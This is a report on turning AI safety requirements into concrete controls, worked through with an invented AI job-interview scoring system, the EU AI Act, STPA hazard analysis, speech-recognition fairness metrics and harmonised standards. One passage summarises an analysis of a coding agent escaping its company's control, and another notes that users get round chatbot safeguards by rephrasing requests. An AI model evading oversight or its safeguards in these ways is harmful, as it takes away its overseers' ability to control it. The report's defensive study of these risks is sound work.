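# Turning AI safety requirements into controls in law, human oversight and software

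## What a requirement is, what a control is, and where controls sit

An AI safety requirement states what must be true of an AI system and its use for harm to stay acceptably unlikely. A control, or safeguard, is a specific measure that prevents, detects, limits or repairs a harm, such as a test before release or a reviewer with the power to overrule a score. Laws and company policies state requirements, but engineers and reviewers need specific controls to build and carry out, so someone has to turn the requirements into controls. In the European Union this is now a legal problem as well as an engineering one, because the AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems in general terms and doesn't specify most of the engineering.

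The running example is an invented case. An employer with 3,000 applicants a year asks each of them to record spoken answers to a fixed set of questions. It buys an AI system that turns the recordings into text, scores the text from 0 to 100 against the criteria for the job, and gives recruiters a ranked list, from which they choose whom to invite. In the Act's terms, the software company that develops and sells the system is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

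The employer's own policy requires the system to be accurate, fair and overseen by people, and the Act's requirements are much the same. Annex III of the Act, its list of high-risk uses, includes systems that evaluate job candidates. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classes as high-risk a system that scores applicants' written or oral answers and ranks them. A tool that only schedules interviews is not high-risk, because it has no influence on who gets the job. The provider and the employer have until 2 December 2027 to comply, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

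### Why the words fix no design

The usual measure of whether a transcript is "accurate" is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If an applicant says "I have not missed a deadline in six years" in a 200-word answer and the transcript drops only the "not", the error rate is half a percent, but the applicant now appears to admit missing a deadline. A transcript that drops twenty filler words from an answer of the same length has an error rate of 10 percent but keeps the meaning.

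The scoring has the same problem. If only 5 applicants in 100 suit the job, a system that rejects everybody is right 95 percent of the time. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin-cancer app that claims "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that an app that never detected it could score about as well. The paper identifies four choices behind any accuracy figure: which metric to use, how to weigh several metrics against each other, what data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold for a pass. Each choice includes a judgement about which errors are worse. The Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" without specifying any of the four, and when the paper was written, no adopted standard, guideline or court decision had specified them either.

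EU product-safety law is deliberately vague. It sets only "essential requirements", meaning results to achieve or risks to address, and leaves the technical solutions to other documents so that the law does not go out of date as technology changes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept that this has worked for many traditional products but doubt that it will work as smoothly for AI, where performance is statistical and the acceptable error depends on who bears it.

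"Fair" is no more definite. It could mean that the transcriber makes equally few errors for every accent, or that equally qualified applicants from every group have the same chance of an invitation, and a system can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For "overseen by people", Article 14 of the Act lists what the overseers must be able to do: understand the system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, override its output, and stop it. The list doesn't specify how many recordings an employer's recruiter should listen to. The same article is more exact about certain biometric identification systems, for which it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

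### Requirement, specification, control, hazard, residual risk

For the interview system, one requirement might be that scores must reflect what applicants said. That is too imprecise to test. A specification is a requirement written precisely enough that a test or an inspection can show whether it is met. An example is "on 500 recorded answers, at least 100 from each accent group we expect, the word error rate stays below 8 percent in every group." These numbers are placeholders, and the real ones would need to be properly derived. Article 9 of the Act in effect requires the provider to write a specification, because it requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

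A specification still describes a result, and a control is something that somebody builds or does to get it. In the example, a program could withhold any score that rests on a doubtful transcript and send the recording to a recruiter. The pairing of requirements and controls comes from information security. In *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the control catalogue of the US standards agency NIST, requirements derive from laws, policies and the needs of the people at risk, and organisations select controls to satisfy them. NIST's glossary entry for *security controls* treats "safeguards" and "countermeasures" as synonyms. In the catalogue's fifth revision, NIST deleted from each control the statement of whether the computer system or the organisation must satisfy it, which separates the decision about what a control must achieve from the decision about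 who or what carries it out.

"Hazard" comes from safety engineering. In the *STPA Handbook*, a hazard analysis manual, John Thomas defines it as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. A loss is anything the people concerned find unacceptable. In his nuclear plant example, engineers cannot control the wind or move the nearby city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. In the interview system, the loss is that a qualified applicant misses an invitation because of words wrongly attributed to them. The hazard is that the system ranks an applicant on a transcript that misstates their answer. Whether the loss follows depends on factors such as how close the applicant is to the cut-off and whether anyone listens to the recording.

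Thomas also warns against using the word "unsafe" in the description of a hazard, since the hazard is supposed to explain what "unsafe" means. "The system scores applicants unfairly" fails for the same reason, because it leaves "unfairly" unexplained. A hazard belongs to the whole system, so it can arise when no part has failed. For example, the transcriber could mark doubtful words as inaudible and the scoring model could give fewer points to answers with gaps, both as designed. Applicants whose speech is hard for the transcriber to process would then lose points.

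Some evidence suggests that bad transcripts hurt speakers even when the judges are human. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed 207 American participants one-minute clips of talks, one with accurate subtitles and one with error-prone ones, and used AI-generated voices to give the same speaker either an American or an Indian accent. On a five-point scale, bad subtitles lowered the speaker's rating from 3.98 to 3.48 with the Indian accent and from 3.88 to 3.43 with the American one. The accent made no detectable difference when the subtitles were equally bad. So the disadvantage would come from the error rate, which earlier research found to be higher for some groups, including Black Americans. The experiment was not much like a job interview, since the raters were not recruiters and the bad subtitles came from the worst of seven transcription services, which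 got nearly a third of the words wrong. A better transcriber should do less harm, but the experiment did not measure how much less.

Residual risk is the risk that remains when all controls are in place. Suppose that 4 percent of transcripts distort an answer, which affects 120 applicants a year, and that the controls catch three quarters of them. Thirty distorted applications still go through, and some of those applicants would otherwise have got an invitation. Article 9 requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, be "judged to be acceptable". Engineers can estimate how many distorted applications will go through, but somebody has to decide whether that number is acceptable and defend the decision. The article also sets an order of preference: removing or reducing the risk through design as far as is technically feasible, then adding controls for what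 design cannot eliminate, and giving the deployer information and, where appropriate, training.

The terms "provider", "deployer" and "essential requirement" come from product-safety law, the third field from which this report takes its vocabulary. The three fields do not always define terms the same way. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and "control" as the ability to steer or halt a system. Here, "hazard" always means a state and "control" always means a measure.

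### Law, people and software

A control can sit in one of three layers: law, human oversight or software.

Many requirements come from law, but legal duties and penalties are also controls, since they change what firms do before any system runs. The *STPA Handbook* counts regulation, insurance and the courts as means of controlling safety, along with interlocks and maintenance procedures. Law is best at binding parties whom nobody else involved can command. The employer cannot inspect the provider's training data, but the Act obliges the provider to examine that data for bias and to document accuracy for the relevant groups, and lets authorities impose fines of up to €15 million for breaches of the high-risk requirements. A statute cannot, however, correct an error as it happens. When the transcript loses its "not", no inspector is there to notice, and a fine two years later will not get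 the applicant an interview. Contracts and company policies have the same strength and weakness on a smaller scale.

People are best at handling cases nobody planned for. A recruiter who listens to the recording can tell that an applicant with a stammer gave an excellent answer, or that a barking dog ruined the audio. Article 14 gives human oversight much the same role, aiming it in particular at risks that persist despite the other requirements. But people tire, and they pay less attention to the fortieth recording of the day than to the fourth. Bengio and colleagues add that people tend to trust automated output more than it deserves, which is called automation bias, and that some decisions come too fast for anyone to review. The subtitle experiment is also a reason for caution, because its participants could hear every word the speaker said and still marked the speaker down for the software's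 mistakes.

Software does not tire, so a program that checks the quality of every transcript will check the three-thousandth as thoroughly as the first, at almost no extra cost. But it acts only on what its developers built it to recognise. If the check relies on the transcriber's own estimate of its confidence, it will pass a wrong transcript when that estimate is high. Bengio and colleagues found the same pattern in general-purpose AI systems such as chatbots, where technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in every context and users can sometimes get round them by rephrasing a request. They also cite research in which chatbots were more likely to behave harmfully in languages that were rare in their training data. An interview transcriber is a much narrower product, but an accent that is rare in its training data seems likely to cause similar trouble.

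### What a control does to a harm

Controls also differ in when they act. A preventive control keeps the hazard from arising, a detecting control reveals it, a limiting control reduces the resulting harm, and a repairing control corrects what went wrong. The Act makes similar distinctions without defining them. Article 15 calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on a system. Each kind of control can sit in any layer. The table gives one possible control of each kind for the distorted transcript. The legal entries are types of duty or right, and not every legal system provides all of them.

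| | Prevent | Detect | Limit | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Provider's duty to test before sale | Employer's duty to monitor performance | Authority's power to suspend the system | Applicant's right to a new assessment |
| **Human oversight** | Specialist approves the questions and test results before first use | Recruiter listens to a sample of recordings | Recruiter sets aside the scores of a suspect batch | Recruiter rescores the answer and reopens the application |
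| **Software** | Recording page rejects noisy audio | Program flags doubtful transcripts | Program keeps flagged scores out of the ranking | Program recalculates past scores after a correction |

The columns depend on one another. Detection alone does not help the applicant, because a flag has no effect if no recruiter opens it. Repair requires someone to notice the error, and the applicant is badly placed to do so because a rejection email does not include a transcript. An employer that relied on complaints to find its mistakes would probably find very few.

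### Coverage and redundancy

Coverage is the share of identified hazards that have at least one working control. An employer that lists ten hazards and has working controls for eight of them has 80 percent coverage. Hazards missing from the list do not lower the figure, so the quality of the list matters as much as the percentage.

Redundancy means having more than one control against the same hazard, so that one can fail without harm. A second control adds less if it fails for the same reasons as the first. For example, a recruiter who checks a score by rereading the faulty transcript will miss the same "not" that the software missed.

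## How a general aim becomes a testable requirement

The employer's policy calls for a "fair" system, which partly means that no applicant should lose out because of how they speak. Nobody can test a system against that aim as it stands. Turning it into a test takes several steps, each involving a choice that the aim leaves open.

The hazard is a score based on a faulty transcript. Ruling it out gives a constraint, which is a condition the system must always meet: the employer must not use such a score. This constraint is narrower than the aim. Even if every transcript were perfect, applicants could still lose an invitation because of how they speak, for example if the scoring model rewards long sentences or a recruiter dislikes their accent. Those are separate hazards, and each needs its own constraint.

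The constraint also needs a definition of "faulty". A reasonable one is that a transcript is faulty if a trained listener, comparing it with the recording, would find that it changes the substance of the answer. But applying this definition to every applicant would mean listening to 3,000 interviews, which would leave the employer with little need for the software. So the specification has to use signs of a faulty transcript that are easier to check. Here it uses the word error rate for each accent group, which the provider measures before release, and the transcriber's confidence estimate, which is available for every interview.

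### Deriving constraints with STPA

Thinking about one unlucky applicant reveals this hazard, but it won't reliably reveal the others. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is more systematic, and treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes it in four steps.

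The analysts begin by listing the losses, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that follow. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, to whom, and what information comes back. In the interview system, the provider's release team controls the transcriber, a checking program controls which scores enter the ranking, and the recruiter controls who gets an invitation. Next, the analysts take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA has four types of unsafe command. For "withhold this score", they would be:

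- The program fails to withhold a score that rests on a faulty transcript.
- The program withholds scores that rest on good transcripts, and the recruiter gets so many interviews to assess that they stop listening carefully.
- The program withholds the score too late, after the recruiter has seen the ranking.
- The program releases the score too soon, before anybody has listened to the recording.

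The last step is to look for causes. The program might have the right information but apply the wrong rule. The confidence estimate might be high for a wrong transcript. The command might get lost, for instance because the ranking page shows an old copy of the score. Or the command might arrive but have no effect because the recruiter has already exported the list to a spreadsheet. Testing the transcriber would not reveal the spreadsheet problem, which leads to a new constraint that nobody can export a ranking until the checks have finished.

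Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a harder case, an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They focus on two losses: the company loses intellectual property or other proprietary information, or people lose control over its code and infrastructure. One of their eight hazards is that the company integrates the AI's output without effective independent verification, and from this they derive a constraint in three forms. Someone must verify the output before it is integrated. If unverified output gets in anyway, the system must detect it and stop it from spreading. If unverified output has already caused losses, the company must find everything affected and return to a known safe state. Other constraints require safeguards to match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities, require the company to keep its safety tests independent of the system they evaluate,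 and limit how much slower than the AI oversight may be.

The three forms also apply to the interview system. The employer may not use a score based on a faulty transcript. If such a score enters the ranking, someone must find and remove it before the invitations go out. If the invitations have already gone out, the employer must trace and reassess the affected applicants.

STPA does not produce a full specification, though, because someone must still define "effective" and "independent" before anyone can check them. The list of hazards may also be incomplete. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate about 250 ways commands could go wrong, checked them, and condensed them into a few dozen types. They describe these types as candidates, not a complete list. They worked from public documents about a generic company, so they could not confirm that any of these failures happens in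 practice.

### Setting the numbers

Suppose the specification requires that the average word error rates of any two accent groups differ by less than 3 percentage points. The number is a placeholder, but it is not easy to meet. Sheard (2025) studied how Australian employers use AI hiring systems in *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*. According to a news report on the study in the AI Incident Database, one vendor put its word error rate below 10 percent for English speakers in the United States and between 12 and 22 percent for non-native speakers with accents from other countries. That vendor would fail the requirement for at least some accents.

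A requirement needs a limit on the gap between groups as well as a good overall error rate, because the overall rate can hide large differences, as *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of the research, points out. In *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025), one speech model had an average error rate of 27.1 percent across 26 accent groups, with a gap of 37.6 points between the best-served and worst-served groups. A smaller model had a slightly worse average, 29 percent, but a gap of only 29 points, so an employer that chose by the average would get the model with the larger gap.

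How the gap is measured matters too. If one system gets 2 percent of words wrong for one group and 4 percent for another, and a second system gets 15 and 20 percent wrong, the second has the larger difference but the first has the larger ratio. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) uses the ratio because it does not depend on the overall level of error. The difference seems more relevant for the interview system, since applicants are harmed by the number of wrong words, not the ratio.

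Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, recommend computing an error rate for each speaker first and then averaging over the speakers in the group. Otherwise a speaker who contributed half of a group's recordings would largely determine its result. They also give a formula for the number of speakers, n, that a test needs in each group:

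n > 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap the test should be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the error rate between speakers. The two z values depend on how sure the tester wants to be of avoiding a false alarm and of detecting a real gap. Herron and colleagues get about 35 speakers per group for a gap of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 15 points, 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. Detecting a gap of 3 points would take about 390 speakers per group, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. More recordings from the same people help only a little, since the differences between people remain.

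The specification also has to define a pass. Herron and colleagues count a system as fair if the gap is statistically negligible. Used as a pass mark, this rule makes smaller tests easier to pass, because they are less likely to detect a gap. With 20 speakers per group and the same spread between speakers, a measured gap of 7 points would not be statistically significant, and the system would pass. It's safer to require the provider to show with 95 percent confidence that the true gap is below 3 points. With 400 speakers per group, the measured gap would then have to be below about 1.3 points. With 100 per group, even a measured gap of zero would not be enough.

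So far this covers only groups, but the aim applies to every applicant. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* also notes that a system can be fair across groups and still be unfair to individual speakers. For example, the transcriber may work well for an accent group overall but poorly for an applicant in that group who stammers. To protect such applicants, the specification adds a confidence threshold. If the transcriber's confidence in an interview falls below it, the program withholds the score and a person assesses the interview.

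To set the threshold, the provider can have people mark which test transcripts change the substance of an answer, then count how many of these each possible threshold would catch. Suppose again that 120 of the 3,000 transcripts a year are faulty. One threshold might send 300 interviews to recruiters and catch 90 of the faulty ones. A stricter threshold might send 750 and catch 108. If each assessment takes 15 minutes, the stricter threshold takes about 110 more hours of work a year and protects 18 more applicants. These figures are invented, but any real threshold involves the same trade-off. The employer has to judge whether the extra hours are worth it, because statistics cannot settle that question. The catch rate also has to hold for each accent group, because if the transcriber gives high confidence scores to wrong transcripts of one accent, the threshold protects those speakers least.

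### Who does what, and what would show it

Each part of the requirement now needs a layer, a control and some evidence. This is one possible division.

| Part of the requirement | Layer | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the accent gap below the limit | Law | Contract obliges the provider to test every release and share the results | Test report with speakers per group, source of the recordings and margin of error |
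| Withhold doubtful scores | Software | Program keeps scores below the confidence threshold out of the ranking | Trials with deliberately bad audio, and logs of every withheld score |
| Assess those interviews fairly | Human oversight | Recruiter listens and scores without seeing the software's score | Record of who listened and when, and a second recruiter's scores for a sample |
| Find what the threshold misses | Human oversight | Recruiter checks a random sample of interviews above the threshold | Number of faulty transcripts in the sample, by accent group |
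| Accept or reject the remaining risk | Human oversight | Named manager decides before each hiring round | Signed decision with the figures and the reasons |

The random sample is easy to leave out, and without it the other evidence could appear satisfactory while the system fails. The logs can show that recruiters assessed every interview the program withheld, but they contain nothing about the faulty transcripts it let through. The contract could take its test method from a harmonised standard, if a suitable one exists.

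### What refinement can lose

Some terms are still vague after refinement. "Accent group", for example, is unclear until somebody defines the groups. Herron and colleagues mention a dataset with a single "Asian" dialect category that covers speakers from both South and East Asia, so a good result for one could hide a bad result for the other. They favour groups that are as narrow as possible, such as older women with a particular regional accent, but note that narrower groups contain fewer speakers, so the results reflect a few individuals more than the group. An employer with 3,000 applicants will probably have to merge some groups and explain why.

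A bigger problem is that the measure may be a poor proxy for the aim. *AI can't hear everyone equally* (Axios, 2025) warned that transcription errors can lead to biased hiring, which is the assumption behind the gap limit. But Hickman, Langer and colleagues tested this assumption in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* (2025) and mostly did not find the effect. They transcribed two sets of mock video interviews, one of 1,014 and one of 414, with one human and four automatic methods. The commercial services were significantly less accurate for some groups in nearly all comparisons by language background, race and gender. But when the researchers trained scoring models on the different transcripts, the transcription bias did not lead to meaningful bias in the scores.

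If that result holds for the employer's system, the provider could spend a lot of money on closing the accent gap and change very few scores. It would make more sense to test the scores directly, by scoring the same answers from a human transcript and from the automatic one. The specification could then limit, for each group, how often the two scores differ by more than a few points. This test is closer to the aim, but it costs more because people have to transcribe the test answers. The study doesn't justify dropping the transcription test altogether, though. It covered correlations and average scores for whole groups, so it doesn't show what happens to an individual applicant whose transcript loses a "not". It also used mock interviews, and a commercial scoring model may react to errors differently.

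Carlucci and colleagues include this problem in their list of causes. A controller gets accurate information, but about something that only correlates with what it needs to know. The transcriber's confidence is another example, because it can be high even when the transcript is wrong.

A provider can also pass a test without cheating and still not serve its aim. It could meet the gap limit by making the transcriber worse for the groups it serves best, so the specification also needs a maximum error rate for every group. It could test on people reading prepared sentences, although applicants speak freely and often from noisy rooms. It could also leave out speakers with extreme error rates. Herron and colleagues suggest that researchers may do this because one unusual voice can distort the average of a small group. That is sensible in research, but in a safety test the unusual voice may belong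 to the kind of applicant the requirement is meant to protect.

The controls can also create unfairness. If the program withholds more scores from one accent group, recruiters will assess more of that group's interviews. If recruiters are stricter than the software, those applicants are at a disadvantage because of how they speak, even though the system meets every numerical requirement in the specification. The employer can check for this by having recruiters score some interviews that the software has also scored.

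A narrow specification can draw attention away from problems it doesn't cover. Sheard identifies six ways that employers' use of AI hiring systems creates a risk of discrimination, including the training data, how the employer sets up the system, and a failure to make reasonable adjustments for people with disabilities. An applicant who cannot use the recording page never produces a transcript, so they won't be counted in any transcription test.

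### Can a test settle what is fair?

Some critics would object that even better measures cannot settle what is fair or how much risk is acceptable. Cristiano and Angelini's *A Preliminary Investigation of a Methodology for Technically Informed Drafting and Revision* summarises earlier work by Selbst and colleagues on this difficulty. Nobody can implement a principle that is too general, but a version that is too specific fails to capture the social situation it is about. The paper adds that laws sometimes assume more certainty or measurability than the technology can offer.

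The interview system shows why the objection is serious. A gap of 3 points might be tolerable if recruiters listen to most of the recordings, but not if they invite the top twenty candidates without listening to any. The right limit depends on how the employer uses the ranking, how much the job matters to applicants, and arguably whether the applicants had any say. A provider that sets one limit for all its customers cannot account for these differences.

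A specification can require a judgement and a record of it instead of a numerical test. For example, it could read: "Before each hiring round, the head of recruitment and a staff representative review the error rates by accent group, listen to the ten interviews with the lowest confidence, and record whether the system is fit for this job and why. If either of them says no, recruiters assess every interview themselves." An inspector can check whether these people met, what information they had and whether they gave reasons, without needing a theory of fairness. Carlucci and colleagues defend STPA in a similar way. They concede that different analysts would find different hazards, but argue that the method is meant to make such judgements auditable, not to eliminate them.

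This reply seems right, but it means the inspector can conclude from the record only that the right people looked at the right evidence, not that they decided well. Two people who approve every hiring round with the same copied sentence would technically comply. The employer can make that harder, for instance by comparing past decisions with faulty transcripts found later or by checking whether the reviewers have ever refused approval, but it cannot remove the need to trust somebody's judgement.

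### How practitioners do it

There is little direct evidence of how development teams turn legal text into tasks. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) provides some from a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers, who was also the company's AI governance officer, extracted 14 requirements from the AI Act. In November 2025, eight members of the team spent 90 minutes in a workshop turning them into actions.

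The team reacted to the requirements in three ways. Some requirements converged with what the developers wanted anyway, some matched existing practice, and some seemed disconnected from their work. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed up one requirement of each kind for eight weeks:

| Requirement | Reaction | Work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Convergence | About 32 person-hours to install a monitoring tool | Useful for tracing customers' errors, but only partly meets the Act's logging article |
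| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Existing practice | About 2 hours to check and document | Already met, with no change to the product |
| Technical documentation | Disconnection | About 8 hours to draw architecture diagrams | Incomplete, and developers rated its value beyond compliance as "negligible" |

The tool recorded which customer organisation used the AI but not which person. For certain high-risk systems, the Act requires the log to identify the people who verify the results. An employer using the interview system with this kind of log could show that somebody at the company had opened a withheld interview, but not that the person was a trained recruiter.

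The requirements that seemed disconnected included technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance, and the developers rated all three as high effort and low impact. This is worrying because those activities produce the list of hazards, the test data and much of the evidence. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers engage with requirements that help users or themselves, and treat those that mainly serve auditors as box-ticking. That is a danger for any specification that relies on written judgements. The wording was part of the problem. One participant said the requirements "could mean everything and nothing", even after Jarvers had simplified the legal language. Other teams may well react differently, because the study covered one company with products outside the high-risk category and was done by a governance officer studying his own colleagues.

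For *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) questioned more people in less depth, interviewing ten experts, half from industry and half from universities, and then surveying 15 practitioners. Fourteen of the 15 considered the Act at least rather important for their work. Six relied on documented checklists, tables or wikis for compliance in their projects, and nobody reported collecting evidence automatically. Only one respondent's organisation had fully implemented and monitored its internal requirements.

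We can infer very little about companies in general from these numbers. With 15 respondents, a single answer changes a result by almost 7 percentage points. Even in a random sample of that size, six out of 15 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 20 to 64 percent, and "nobody" with a share of up to nearly one in five. The sample was also not random, because Lai and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and attracted people who were already interested in the Act. They call their results exploratory. The survey does establish that some organisations that care about the Act still work by hand, which fits the start-up's experience, but it doesn't measure how common that is.

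Software may be able to do part of this work. TERE4AI is an open-source tool that reads a system's documentation, works out its risk level under the Act, and uses a language model to write requirements for it, each citing the relevant provisions. In November 2026, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues ran it on two open-source systems, one that ranks CVs for hiring and one that analyses medical images (*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, 2026). It produced 250 requirements, and five experts in AI ethics rated a sample of 37. A majority of the experts found all 37 correct and complete, 35 clear, and 36 specific to the system.

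The ratings are encouraging, but they can't show which requirements are better than others. Almost every score was a 4 or a 5 out of 5, and the statistic for agreement between the experts was close to zero, roughly the level expected by chance. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also used a second language model as a judge, but it matched the experts no better than a rule that approves everything would have. None of the experts was a lawyer, and they checked each requirement against the provisions it cited, but not whether those were the right provisions. The documentation was also thin, so 38 of the 44 facts that the tool looks for were unknown for the hiring tool and 39 for the medical one.

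Some of the experts also noticed that subjectively worded requirements didn't specify how much developers had to do or how anyone would verify that they had done it. So the tool can apparently turn the law into requirements for a particular system, but someone still has to write the specification for the subjectively worded ones.

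## How laws and technical standards specify controls

Legal systems differ in who decides what a law's vague terms require. The European Union leaves most of this to standards bodies, which write technical documents that providers may follow. In China, an official committee has set test sizes and pass rates. California requires the largest AI developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. The choice determines how much an engineer can learn from the official text and who is responsible for the level of safety.

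### Open requirements and harmonised standards

Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act contain the requirements for a high-risk system. Article 8 tells providers to take account of the state of the art. Articles 9 to 14 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, information for deployers and human oversight, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider, as an organisation, to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring its products. These articles contain almost no numbers.

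EU product law has worked this way since 1985, according to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman. Harmonised standards fill in the technical details. The Commission requests a standard, a European standards body drafts it, and the Commission checks the result and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, drafts the standards for the AI Act.

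Citation gives the standard a legal effect called the presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that a provider that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, and if they disagree, they have to show why. A provider may meet the requirements in another way, but then it has to show that it complies. The presumption doesn't extend to requirements that the standard leaves out, and evidence can overturn it. If the interview provider followed an accuracy standard but recruiters found that the transcriber regularly dropped the word "not", following the standard would not be enough to prove that the provider met the legal accuracy requirement.

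### One requirement, from article to procedure

Quality management is the only area where this process is complete. Article 17 includes a procedure for managing changes to a high-risk system. This matters for the interview system because a new version of the transcriber could be better on average but worse for one accent group. The last row of the table is an invented example.

| Step | Who writes it | What it contains |
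|---|---|---|
| Article 17 | EU legislators | A duty to have procedures for managing modifications |
| Standardisation request | European Commission | An instruction to cover every element of Article 17 |
| EN 18286 | CEN and CENELEC | Requirements for a quality management system, with a clause on changes to AI systems in the 2025 draft |
| Company procedure | Provider | "Before each release, the test team reruns the accent test with 400 speakers per group. The release manager rejects any version that exceeds the limit and tells employers what has changed." |

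The request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas. For most of them, it requires little more than that the standards cover the whole of the relevant article. Its general rules are more demanding. Where applicable, standards must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". Each standard must also have an annex that links its clauses to the provisions of the Act and lists any relevant requirement the standard doesn't fully cover. Providers can use this annex to see how much of the Act the presumption of conformity covers.

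CEN-CENELEC's draft quality standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes quality as compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers. It has clauses on verification, data management, suppliers, changes, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. But a quality management standard for every kind of AI system could hardly include the 400 speakers or the limit on the accent gap, so the provider must get these from its own specification or a standard on accuracy.

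The request is unusually specific about accuracy, which it defines as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. It distinguishes this from "statistical accuracy", which is only one possible metric. By that definition, a transcript that omits a single "not" can be inaccurate even with an error rate of half a percent. The standard must require providers to choose, declare and reliably measure their metrics. Where justified, it must also set out metrics for particular kinds of system, to be measured "against suitably defined levels". A future standard could therefore contain an error limit for transcription systems used in hiring, but the committee could decide that such a limit isn't justified.

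The legal effect of following EN 18286 is also in some doubt. The request describes the presumption of conformity as applying to Articles 9 to 15, but the quality standard supports Article 17. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes it more broadly, as covering the "corresponding requirements and obligations". On either reading, the standard gives the interview provider no presumption that its transcripts are accurate.

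### Where the standards stand in December 2026

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which has applied since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The standard requires the interview provider to have a release procedure but does not specify which releases to reject, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that it "changes everything" seems too strong.

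It is so far the only harmonised standard for the Act. European Parliament Research reported in October that all the others, including those on human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, were still in development. The risk-management draft, prEN 18228, went to public enquiry in May 2026. For logging, transparency and human oversight, it refers readers to another draft, prEN 18229-1, whose year it gives as "20XX".

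The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. It then extended the deadline to August 2025, which the standards bodies also missed. The amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives two reasons why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The standards were late, and member states were slow to set up their authorities and their arrangements for conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act before it goes on sale.

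The Omnibus moved the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the interview system. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, and no later than the two dates that now apply. Parliament and the Council objected to this condition and insisted on fixed dates.

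Under the Commission's plan, the duties could have started sooner if the standards had been ready early, but nobody would have known the starting date far in advance. Fixed dates let everyone plan, but applicants have to wait until December 2027 even if the standards are finished before then. Neither option guarantees that providers will have standards to follow when the duties begin. EN 18286 took about nine months from public enquiry to adoption and another three to citation. At the same pace, the risk-management standard would appear in the Official Journal around May 2027, about seven months before the interview provider has to comply. That estimate is based on only one standard, and the drafts that had not reached enquiry by May will presumably take longer. The Commission may also have to extend its 2025 request, which expires on 28 February 2027.

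The postponement also affects design decisions. Cuatrecasas explains that if a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. An interview provider that starts selling in November 2027 would therefore have a reason not to change its transcriber, because retraining it to work better for a neglected accent might count as a significant change and trigger all the high-risk duties.

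The Omnibus does, however, make it easier to test for bias, which is an important control. These tests can require sensitive personal data, such as a speaker's ethnic origin, which EU data protection law generally restricts. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems may now use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Cuatrecasas notes that the provision permits this testing but doesn't require it.

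### Numbers in an official standard

In February 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. It applies to chatbots and similar services for the public. The document lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy, and tells providers how to test for them before they register a service with the authorities. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in 2025 with the same general approach. The 2024 text sets these minimum tests, among others:

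| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
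| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

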